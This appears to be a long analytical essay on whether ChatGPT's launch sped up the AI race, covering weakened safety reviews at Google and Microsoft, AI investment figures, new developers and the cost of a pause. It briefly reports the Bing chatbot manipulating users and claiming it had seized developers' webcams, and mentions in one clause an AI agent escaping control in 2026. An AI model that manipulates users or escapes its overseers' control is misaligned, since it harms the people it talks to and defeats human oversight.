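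For Google, recalibrating risk almost certainly meant accepting more of it, though a quicker review may simply be a more efficient one. Google kept accuracy and safety as priorities for its search chatbot. For other products, it would try to curb hateful, dangerous and misleading output rather than prevent it. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, describes a meeting in December 2022. Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, said there that a product might not need to score 99% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. She said 80% or 85% might be enough, although child safety still required 100%.

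When Google announced Bard on 6 February, its publicity included a sample answer that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken the first such pictures in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the error made the news. The error was harmless in itself, but Google had chosen the answer to show off Bard and evidently hadn't checked it.

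One Google employee who tried Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar". Another said it often gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third thought its scuba diving advice could kill someone. In a February internal message viewed by nearly 7,000 people, an employee asked Google not to launch Bard.

In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. According to the *Times*'s sources, she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai says that she corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks, and that senior leaders in product, research and business decided to go ahead. She also says that the reviewers weren't supposed to comment on whether to release Bard, because it was an "experiment".

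Bloomberg's sources said Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. Gennai's defence is nearly as damaging as the accusation, because by her account that label also stopped the safety reviewers from objecting to the launch.

Some people at Google thought the checks on Bard were sufficient and the product was safer than its competitors. An Associated Press reporter who talked to Bard at length saw none of the disturbing behaviour that Microsoft's chatbot had recently shown (Fortune, 2023). That's mildly reassuring, but one conversation is limited evidence about a product meant for millions.

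Google's safety system was also weak before ChatGPT. By early 2021, the company had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, and two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. In *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a January 2023 *Washington Post* report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gebru argued that Google's ethics staff had never had much power. She thought Google had been slow because it had too little to gain by risking its reputation, until ChatGPT threatened its main business. If she was right, any serious competitor would probably have led Google to abandon its caution.

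Pichai suggested in 2025 that ChatGPT's launch didn't change Google's schedule much. He said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He added that the chatbot still had a lot of issues when ChatGPT came out. Google released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

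### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Much of Microsoft's haste came before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. That spring, its ethicists warned in internal documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and degrade critical thinking. That summer, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI. In October, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups.

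ChatGPT's success seems to have added to the pressure. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term. He thought it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things Microsoft could fix later. The same month Microsoft laid off the rest of the ethics team, though its head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

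By then Microsoft had opened its Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, to a limited group of users. The chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him and that he wasn't happily married (Fortune, 2023). *Bing Unbound* collects several such episodes, including one in which the chatbot told a reporter from The Verge that it had taken control of its developers' webcams.

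Microsoft defended itself much as OpenAI would have. *The new Bing & Edge*, its post about the first week of the preview, reported that 71% of users' ratings were positive. The post also acknowledged that in chats of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone. Microsoft blamed this on long sessions confusing the model and on the model's tendency to match the user's tone. It said that developing such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". Within days it limited each chat to five turns, and it soon raised the limit to six. In May, Microsoft (2023) was still praising "learning in the open".

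The company reduced this fault within days of users finding it, but earlier testers had already run into it, so the episode supports the learning argument less than it seems to. Semafor reported that during trials in India in 2022, the chatbot told a user that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another tester wrote on a Microsoft forum that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum didn't seem to know what was going on. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, first said there had been no negative feedback of this kind, then admitted that his team had missed some cases.

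So Microsoft overlooked the evidence of the fault from a limited trial. It noticed the fault after a wider release, but mainly because one of the new users could put his conversation on the front page of the *New York Times*.

Microsoft also seems to have ignored OpenAI's advice. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised by TechYes, OpenAI warned it to move slowly because an early GPT-4 chatbot might give inaccurate and strange answers. In 2026 the *New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. The Indian outlet Madhyamam adds that Microsoft had earlier denied using GPT-4 in those tests but confirmed it after the article appeared. Microsoft had cited GPT-4 in an account of its safety policies as a model that the board reviewed. That may be true of the eventual release, but a review before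 release is much less useful if the company has already tried the model on the public.

This is the clearest case of a rival bypassing a safety check, though ChatGPT probably didn't cause it. OpenAI was urging its partner to slow down around the time it finished ChatGPT in a two-week sprint.

### Meta and Baidu

Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe", although the chatbot had also made racist comments. The *Washington Post* reported that by January 2023 some Meta employees were sharing memos that urged the company to approve AI products faster. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, said the company tried to keep reviews efficient but its priority was making the right decisions.

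Meta's next big release was LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, which it offered to researchers who applied. Within about a week somebody posted LLaMA online for anyone to download, which shows again how easily a restricted release can leak. But the leak is poor evidence that ChatGPT made Meta careless, because LLaMA's release was more cautious than ChatGPT's, and Meta had offered an earlier model on similar terms in May 2022, before ChatGPT launched.

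Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, unveiled Ernie Bot with recorded demonstrations instead of live ones. Robin Li, its chief executive, admitted the chatbot wasn't perfect but said the market demanded it. Baidu's shares fell. ChatGPT may well have hurried the announcement, but Baidu at first gave access only to invited users, and it had to wait for the Chinese government's approval before opening Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August.

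### "Decoding Intentions"

The best-known case against OpenAI came from Helen Toner, one of its own directors. In October 2023, she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions* at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper is about costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer if they fail to keep their word. A public promise to test every model is an example, because the company would lose some of its reputation if it broke the promise.

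In a case study on the release of language models, the paper argued that ChatGPT's launch had overshadowed the caution OpenAI signaled four months later, when it published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks. It said the launch had created a sense of urgency at big technology companies, which then tried to speed up or get round their internal safety and ethics reviews. It also acknowledged that GPT-3.5 was already in wide use, which presumably explained why OpenAI hadn't tested ChatGPT in as much detail as GPT-4.

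The paper cites Google's Green Lane as an example of a weakened review, but the *Times* had already reported on it in January, so the example adds little new evidence. The paper also contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude and so avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

That contrast is weaker if, as reported, OpenAI hurried the launch because it had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic's restraint could have slowed the race only if OpenAI had known about it and believed it would last.

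Altman called Toner and told her that the paper "could cause problems", according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in the *Honolulu Star-Advertiser*. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI's handling of data. In an email seen by the *Times*, Altman complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. *Futurism* also quotes him: "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

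Altman had a point that a director's criticism carries weight, and most companies would be annoyed if a director published criticism of them during an investigation. But he reportedly objected to the damage the paper could do, and the published excerpts don't show him disputing what it said about rivals. Toner called the paper merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board. Altman then told other directors that Tasha McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to the *Times*'s sources. McCauley called this "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that Altman remembered the conversations differently. The board dismissed Altman a few weeks later, and Toner lost her seat when he returned.

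### The case for competition

Sarah Myers West, who directs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the rivalry "a race to the bottom" in remarks the institute reproduces. But competition also has defenders. Before ChatGPT, outsiders could rarely examine the best chatbots, because companies like Google mostly kept them private. By the summer of 2023, anyone could compare several, and reporters had already forced Microsoft to change one of them. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on Google's chatbots, saw "some positive changes" from the code red. Before it, even some of Google's engineers had found it hard to get access to the company's most advanced models.

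Competition should improve the qualities that customers can judge, because a search engine that insults people will lose them. Competition does much less to fix faults that users don't notice, and it can make a fault worse when users like it, as many liked ChatGPT's flattery in 2025. LeCun's complaint that the public had rejected BlenderBot for being too careful suggests the same problem.

Learning from users can intensify a race between companies. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that two years of public feedback had given it a real advantage. Noam Shazeer, who left Google to found the chatbot company Character.AI, said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied users' feedback. Rivals lose more by waiting when a company learns more from releasing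 early, so premise 2 can be true in a way that makes premise 5 harder to defend.

### Whether the haste lasted

Fast release is now normal, but it's less clear whether safety checks are weaker than in 2022. In some ways they are clearly stronger. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published frameworks that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The companies now routinely test models for dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that don't appear in the reported reviews of Bard and Bing. The US government also evaluates frontier models before release, though CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) points to a lack of transparency about those evaluations.

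Companies have sometimes given testers much less time than OpenAI gave them for GPT-4, which it tested for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate OpenAI's latest models, compared with several months before. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That's probably true for faults it already knows how to test for, but it's less convincing for faults that take a person weeks to find.

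Google's record is mixed too. An anonymous former employee told Fox Business (2024) that after the code red, the company's risk reviews shifted their focus from possible harm to users towards risk to the business. This is weak evidence because it comes from one disgruntled source. However, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose such information. It told Fortune that it had tested the model before release, and it published a short card later that month.

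By the end of 2025, OpenAI was the company under pressure. Two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" of his own in a 1 December memo. According to Goldman, Altman moved resources to improving ChatGPT, postponed advertising and other projects, and promised a new reasoning model the following week. The memo shows that the companies were still racing. But unlike the reports on Google in 2023, Goldman's account contains no sign that anyone lowered a safety standard or overruled a reviewer.

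Some of the standards now take competition into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether they had been met, and it would do so while a competitor was ahead.

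Anthropic, which *Decoding Intentions* had praised for its patience, has moved in the same direction. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Under the revised policy, Anthropic promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The clause would therefore not oblige it to wait when it is level with its rivals, which is when a race is likely to be most intense. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Toner called it a positive sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that how long such efforts lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

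## How much money followed, and which new developers entered?

The leading AI companies have now promised to spend a lot of money and have many rivals who would carry on without them, which makes it harder for them to pause. Private investment in generative AI, which produces things like text, images and code, rose from about $3 billion in 2022 to $170.9 billion in 2025. But some of the money and some of the rivals would have arrived without ChatGPT.

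### Measuring the money

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the most useful investment series in its annual AI Index. The series covers venture capital and other private financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It leaves out acquisitions, share offerings, and what companies like Google spend on their own AI.

| Year | Private investment in generative AI | Private investment in all AI |
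|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $3 billion | $113.0 billion |
| 2023 | $25.2 billion | $104.3 billion |
| 2024 | under $57 billion | $151.5 billion |
| 2025 | $170.9 billion | $344.7 billion |

The totals for all AI include generative AI. The first two generative AI figures come from the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, which showed funding growing nearly eightfold in a year. The other figures come from the 2026 edition, which shows that generative AI investment grew by over 200% in 2025, implying less than $57 billion in 2024. HAI revises its data between editions, so small differences don't mean much.

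Total investment in AI had peaked at $145.4 billion in 2021 and was still falling in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. So investors at first mostly moved money into generative AI from other kinds of AI, and the large increase in the total came later.

The biggest cloud companies spend even more than these investors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used company filings to add up the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including equipment on long leases. According to its *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars*, the total grew by 70% a year after March 2023 and reached nearly $500 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the total would be $770 billion in 2026 on that trend, and that first-quarter spending was on track. Silicon Canals cites an estimate that AI accounts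 for roughly 75% of such spending in 2026.

Much of that money goes to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. Its reported data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 to $115.2 billion in the year ending January 2025.

OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, and another $122 billion a year later at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Its annualised revenue (roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had reached about $25 billion by early 2026. Anthropic has grown faster. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $87 million in January 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it has since reached $81 billion, although Anthropic has warned that growth may slow.

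Adding these figures together would count a lot of money more than once. If Microsoft invests a dollar in OpenAI, OpenAI can use it to rent Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft can spend it on Nvidia's chips. The same dollar then appears as private investment, capital spending and chip revenue.

### What was already under way

Microsoft was discussing further investment in OpenAI before ChatGPT launched, though people often treat its January 2023 investment as the first big payoff from the chatbot. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, when it put in $1 billion, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 20 October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks about more. That was nearly six weeks before the launch, and before OpenAI had decided to go ahead with it.

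Microsoft announced a "multibillion dollar" investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023. It did not publish the amount, but press reports put it at $10 billion. Two weeks earlier, Semafor had reported proposed terms under which Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its money, and would then hold a 49% stake. The deal valued OpenAI at $29 billion. Microsoft remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Semafor later reported that much of the investment was computing rather than cash.

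ChatGPT may have made Microsoft pay more or sign sooner, but it can't have started the talks. The deal also doesn't explain most of the increase in funding in 2023. New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* lists the deal among that year's largest investments, so HAI's $25.2 billion presumably includes it. Subtracting the whole $10 billion leaves about $15 billion, still around five times the 2022 figure.

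Capital spending was also rising quickly before the launch. Voronoi, a data visualisation site, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, which is growth of about 32% a year. At that rate, the four would have spent about $373 billion in 2025. They spent not much more than that, $416 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

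The gap is much bigger in 2026, when the old trend would give about $491 billion and the figures in Silicon Canals imply about $720 billion. This comparison is rough because the sources define capital spending a little differently. It also favors the view that the money was coming anyway, since spending rarely keeps growing by a third every year without a new reason. Still, ChatGPT doesn't account for all of the increase since 2022, because a boom in cloud computing was already well advanced.

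### The new developers

The table below lists the best-known new developers, along with two that people sometimes wrongly count as responses to ChatGPT.

| Developer | Founded | Stated aim | Funding | Reached the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021, before the launch | Develop AI with a focus on safety | $141 billion before its 2026 share sale | Yes |
| Inflection AI | 2022, before the launch | Give everyone a personal AI | $1.3 billion in June 2023 | No |
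| xAI | March 2023 | Understand the universe | $12 billion in 2024 | Yes, in 2025 |
| Mistral AI | April 2023 | Publish open models and give Europe its own developer | €1.7 billion in September 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek | July 2023, partly planned before the launch | Pursue AGI through research | Its parent, a hedge fund | Briefly, in early 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Build safe superintelligence before selling anything | $3 billion by April 2025 | No public model by the end of 2025 |
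| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Make AI easier to understand and customise | $2 billion in July 2025 | Not by the end of 2025 |

xAI looks most like a response to OpenAI. Elon Musk, OpenAI's estranged co-founder, registered xAI in March 2023. That same month he signed an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He thought OpenAI was teaching its chatbot to be politically correct, and said he wanted one that sought the truth.

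DeepSeek is harder to classify as a new entrant. Its parent, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, had assembled about 10,000 Nvidia chips before ChatGPT came out, so it already had the means to train large models and some interest in doing so, but it didn't set up DeepSeek as a separate company until 2023. DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matched the best American models in February 2025, according to Quartz.

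Ilya Sutskever, a founder of Safe Superintelligence, had been OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, a founder of Thinking Machines, had been its chief technology officer. Both already worked in AI before ChatGPT, so its launch probably mattered more to their investors than to them. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had released a product. It did so in a seed round, which is normally a start-up's first and smallest.

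The market is less crowded than a long list of entrants makes it look. Stanford HAI puts the latest annualised revenue of xAI at $428 million and of Mistral at $400 million, each less than a fiftieth of OpenAI's. But an agreement to slow down has to include any developer that could reach the frontier, even if it earns very little. DeepSeek reached it for a while without outside investors.

### Why more developers make it harder to slow down

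Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement to pause. With three developers, the chance that they all keep it is about 73%. With eight, it's about 43%. These figures assume that companies decide independently, which they don't. Each would be more willing to pause if it could see that the others had stopped, but for the same reason, one company's suspicion of another can undo the agreement.

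In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They broadly agreed about the danger, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that no company could risk slowing down alone.

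In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Leaders of other large AI companies backed the call within days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). But Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down first. It has said that without coordination, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up, The Durango Herald reports. Mowshowitz (2026) found the same position in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which he discusses in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but the other measures had to apply to the whole industry.

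Even companies willing to pause product releases have a legal problem, because an agreement among competitors to do so looks a lot like a cartel restricting output, which American courts treat as automatically illegal. Lawfare calls this a key barrier to coordinating on safety, but adds that the legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause.

All this weakens the argument that developers should hurry towards AGI while a few Western companies could still agree to slow down together. By March 2026 the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one in the comparison Quartz cites. If ChatGPT's success encouraged companies like xAI and DeepSeek to enter, hurrying helped make such an agreement harder to reach.

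### What a pause would cost

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation above $1.4 trillion and expected to raise about $68.5 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Phillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* that the company has also promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on data centres and computing, with roughly half due before the end of 2030. That half comes to about $110 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion. The company has around $200 billion in cash and short-term investments to cover the gap for a while, but its sales will have to keep growing.

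If Anthropic stopped training new models, it could still sell its existing ones, so a short pause might cost it fairly little. In a long pause, customers would start moving to rivals with better models while Anthropic was still paying for computers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to speed up AI development, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A serious pause would probably have to restrict that work.

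Anthropic's founders control a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Anthropic must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission. So investors couldn't easily remove Amodei for pausing. But voting control doesn't help Anthropic pay for data centres, and I think its spending commitments are a bigger obstacle to a pause than the shareholders are.

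OpenAI is in a similar position. Stanford HAI lists a five-year, $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle that begins in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's annualised revenue in early 2026. These obligations don't make stopping impossible, since OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work after an agent escaped in 2026, but a brief pause by one company costs much less than a years-long slowdown.

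A slowdown would also affect people who have never invested in an AI company. In its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, the Bank of England said AI investment had supported global growth, but warned that its financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Anthropic's share sale is an example of circular financing. Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to buy $26 billion of the shares, and Anthropic buys computing from several of these companies.

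The Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put their total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, points out that this total includes items such as future rent and guarantees that the companies may never have to pay, so it isn't a forecast of losses. Other estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 are higher, at $599 billion and more than $680 billion, but EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) shows that they use different definitions, and they cover many of the same debts.

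The Bank said the commitments could come under strain if people lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. Its concern was financial stability, not whether companies could pause, but a long pause would probably lower those expectations. A government that wanted to order one would therefore have to consider the effect on bond markets and pension funds as well as on AI companies, a problem it did not have in 2022.

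### Do more developers spread power?

Some people would regard the new developers as a benefit of the launch. If one company had a large lead in AI, a few executives could decide what everyone else was allowed to do with it. With several developers, customers can leave one they distrust, and governments don't depend on a single supplier. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Someone who fears a monopoly on powerful AI more than a race could reasonably conclude that the extra competition was worth having, even if it made a pause harder.

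Most of these developers, however, rent computers from the same few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Counting developers therefore overstates how widely power over AI is spread.

This concentration might make a slowdown easier to enforce, because a government could supervise five owners of computers more easily than dozens of developers. But those owners have spent the most on the boom, and they don't seem inclined to spend less. Google's Sundar Pichai has said that for his company the "risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting".

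## Did the launch bring more powerful AI nearer?

Premise 5 compares two delays. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private, the public would have started preparing for powerful AI later, but powerful AI might also have arrived later. The launch gave people more time to prepare only if the delay in preparation would have been longer than the delay in powerful AI. Other companies already had chatbots, so preparation would probably have been delayed by months rather than years. The delay in powerful AI is much harder to estimate, and it's unclear which delay would have been longer.

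### The chatbots other companies had

Google could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer there, started the project that produced Meena and then LaMDA, and Noam Shazeer joined him. They asked Google to let outside researchers try the chatbot, to build it into the company's voice assistant, and later to release a public demo. Executives kept refusing, and at least once they said the program fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The two men left Google in late 2021.

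Google had commercial and legal reasons for holding back a chatbot, as well as safety concerns. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and that Google might be liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarised. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, told reporters that the company considered releasing a version in May 2022, dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside Google, and then planned a full release for the end of the year. Lemoine isn't an ideal source because Google fired him, but if he's right, Google nearly launched six months before OpenAI did.

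Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google was still hesitating. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, told staff that such systems make things up when they aren't sure, for example that elephants lay the largest eggs (9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022)). According to Entrepreneur, he also said Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup". Pichai later guessed that Google would have launched a few months after ChatGPT. But NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports that in the same talk he said ChatGPT had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted". If the public came to tolerate faulty chatbots only because of ChatGPT, Google might have kept waiting without it.

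According to its *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, dates the decision to hold it back to that summer, about three months before ChatGPT. Amodei feared that a release would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". NDTV reports that in February 2026 he said the delay had probably gained the world a few months, and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

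Amodei has an interest in telling this story because it makes his company, Anthropic, look responsible. The rumour about Anthropic's chatbot may have hurried OpenAI's launch anyway.

Before ChatGPT, Meta had released BlenderBot, which changed the subject when users asked about religion, and Galactica, which it withdrew after three days. LeCun called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary" and said other companies had matched it. Many observers also believed that Google and Meta had equally good tools they hadn't released, according to Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*.

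The most useful comparison is Character.AI, which Shazeer and De Freitas founded after leaving Google, because it did release a chatbot. It opened its service to everyone in September 2022 and logged hundreds of thousands of interactions in three weeks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*. On 5 December, Bello (2022) wrote on the company's behalf that it was generating more than a billion words a day with models it had trained itself.

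Character.AI's public chatbots generated a lot of text, but Google didn't declare a code red over them. The bots mostly played celebrities and fictional characters, under a warning that everything they said was made up, so people had little reason to ask one for help with a cover letter. Putting a good language model on a public website wasn't enough to start a boom; the product also had to be useful for ordinary tasks, and it may have needed some luck.

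### How much later would another chatbot have caught on?

If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, as some of its staff wanted, the public would have had to wait only three or four months longer, judging by the release dates of GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

That's probably too short, because companies set most of these dates after seeing ChatGPT succeed. Without it, OpenAI might have tested GPT-4 for longer, and Google might have kept its chatbot unreleased. Anthropic says it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, and ChatGPT had helped narrow it. The public might also have shown no more interest in the next chatbot than it did in Character.AI's.

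Without the launch, another chatbot would probably have succeeded three to twelve months later, with six months as a middle guess. It could have taken longer, but only if OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and every developer already paying for GPT-3.5, who could have built a chatbot with it, had all held back or failed.

### A simple sum

If ChatGPT's launch led the public to start preparing G months earlier and brought dangerous systems forward by D months, it changed the time available to prepare by G − D months.

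For illustration, suppose that without the launch dangerous systems would have arrived in November 2030, and that G is 6.

| | Public starts preparing | Dangerous systems arrive | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | May 2023 | November 2030 | 90 months |
| ChatGPT, D = 3 | November 2022 | August 2030 | 93 months |
| ChatGPT, D = 12 | November 2022 | November 2029 | 84 months |

The launch gains three months if D is 3 and loses six if D is 12. Neither result depends on the choice of 2030.

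One common defence of the launch is that somebody else would have released a chatbot soon anyway. That's a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI started a race, but it also weakens the claim that OpenAI gave society time. If a rival would have launched a month later to the same excitement, OpenAI's launch gave society only one extra month and brought more powerful AI nearer by less than that, so it hardly mattered.

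D has to be smaller than G if all the launch did was start the same boom earlier. Say the boom makes AI progress *k* times as fast as before. Starting it G months early means G months at the fast pace instead of the slow one, which gains (*k* − 1) × G months' worth of old-speed progress. At the new speed, that progress would have taken (*k* − 1) × G / *k* months, so:

D = G × (1 − 1/*k*)

If the boom doubles the pace of AI progress, starting it six months early brings dangerous systems forward by three months. This is the favourable case in the table, and D is smaller than G for every value of *k*.

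This favors OpenAI, but it assumes that a rival's launch would have set off an equally big boom. Suppose dangerous systems were 120 months away at the old pace. ChatGPT doubles the pace, so they arrive in 60 months. If Google had instead added a cautious chatbot to its search engine six months later, and this had raised the pace by three quarters, they would have arrived after about 71 months, six at the old pace and 65 at the new one. D is therefore 11 months, and the world has 60 months to prepare after ChatGPT's launch, five fewer than it would have had after Google's.

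So a modest difference in how intense the race is can outweigh the whole benefit of an early start. Critics of the launch therefore need to show that it intensified the race more than a rival's launch would have, not only that OpenAI went first.

G also differs between people. An alignment researcher already at work in 2021 didn't need ChatGPT to start, so for her G is zero and the launch only took away D months, though it may have made the remaining months more productive. One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* thought alignment research had been essentially stuck before GPT-3.5. But researchers could already use GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface, without a public chatbot.

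The sum also gives every month equal weight, though 84 months of hard work are better than 93 months of complacency. If the public had met GPT-4 first, a much more capable system, it might have taken the subject more seriously from the beginning. It might also have panicked and made bad rules.

### Evidence on the speed of progress

If the launch sped up AI, trends in AI development might have steepened around the end of 2022. One such trend is growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Epoch AI found in 2022 that the training compute of notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. In a 2024 update, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, it recommended a figure of four to five times a year and concluded that the overall trend had held. For the leading language models, it puts growth at fivefold a year since 2020.

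This suggests that D is small, but the measurement is too coarse to settle it. Developers get as far in four years of fivefold growth a year as in about four years and eight months of fourfold growth. So if the launch raised growth from the bottom of Epoch AI's range to the top, it has already brought the largest training runs forward by nearly eight months. That is more than the middle guess for G, but it would be very hard to see on a graph.

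The launch could have mattered a great deal even if the trend stayed perfectly steady, because growth might well have slowed without a hugely popular chatbot. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending, and each new generation of models costs more than the last. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected frontier models in 2024 to cost about $1 billion. On that trend, the following generation would cost about $10 billion. A start-up can raise $30 million on an interesting idea, but investors who put up $10 billion will want some sign that people will pay for the product.

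The supply of chips did surge in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The launch can't explain all of this surge, which also followed GPT-4 and was led by Nvidia's new H100 chip. Companies used the new capacity to run models for customers as well as to train them, which may be why the largest training runs stayed close to their old trend while total capacity surged.

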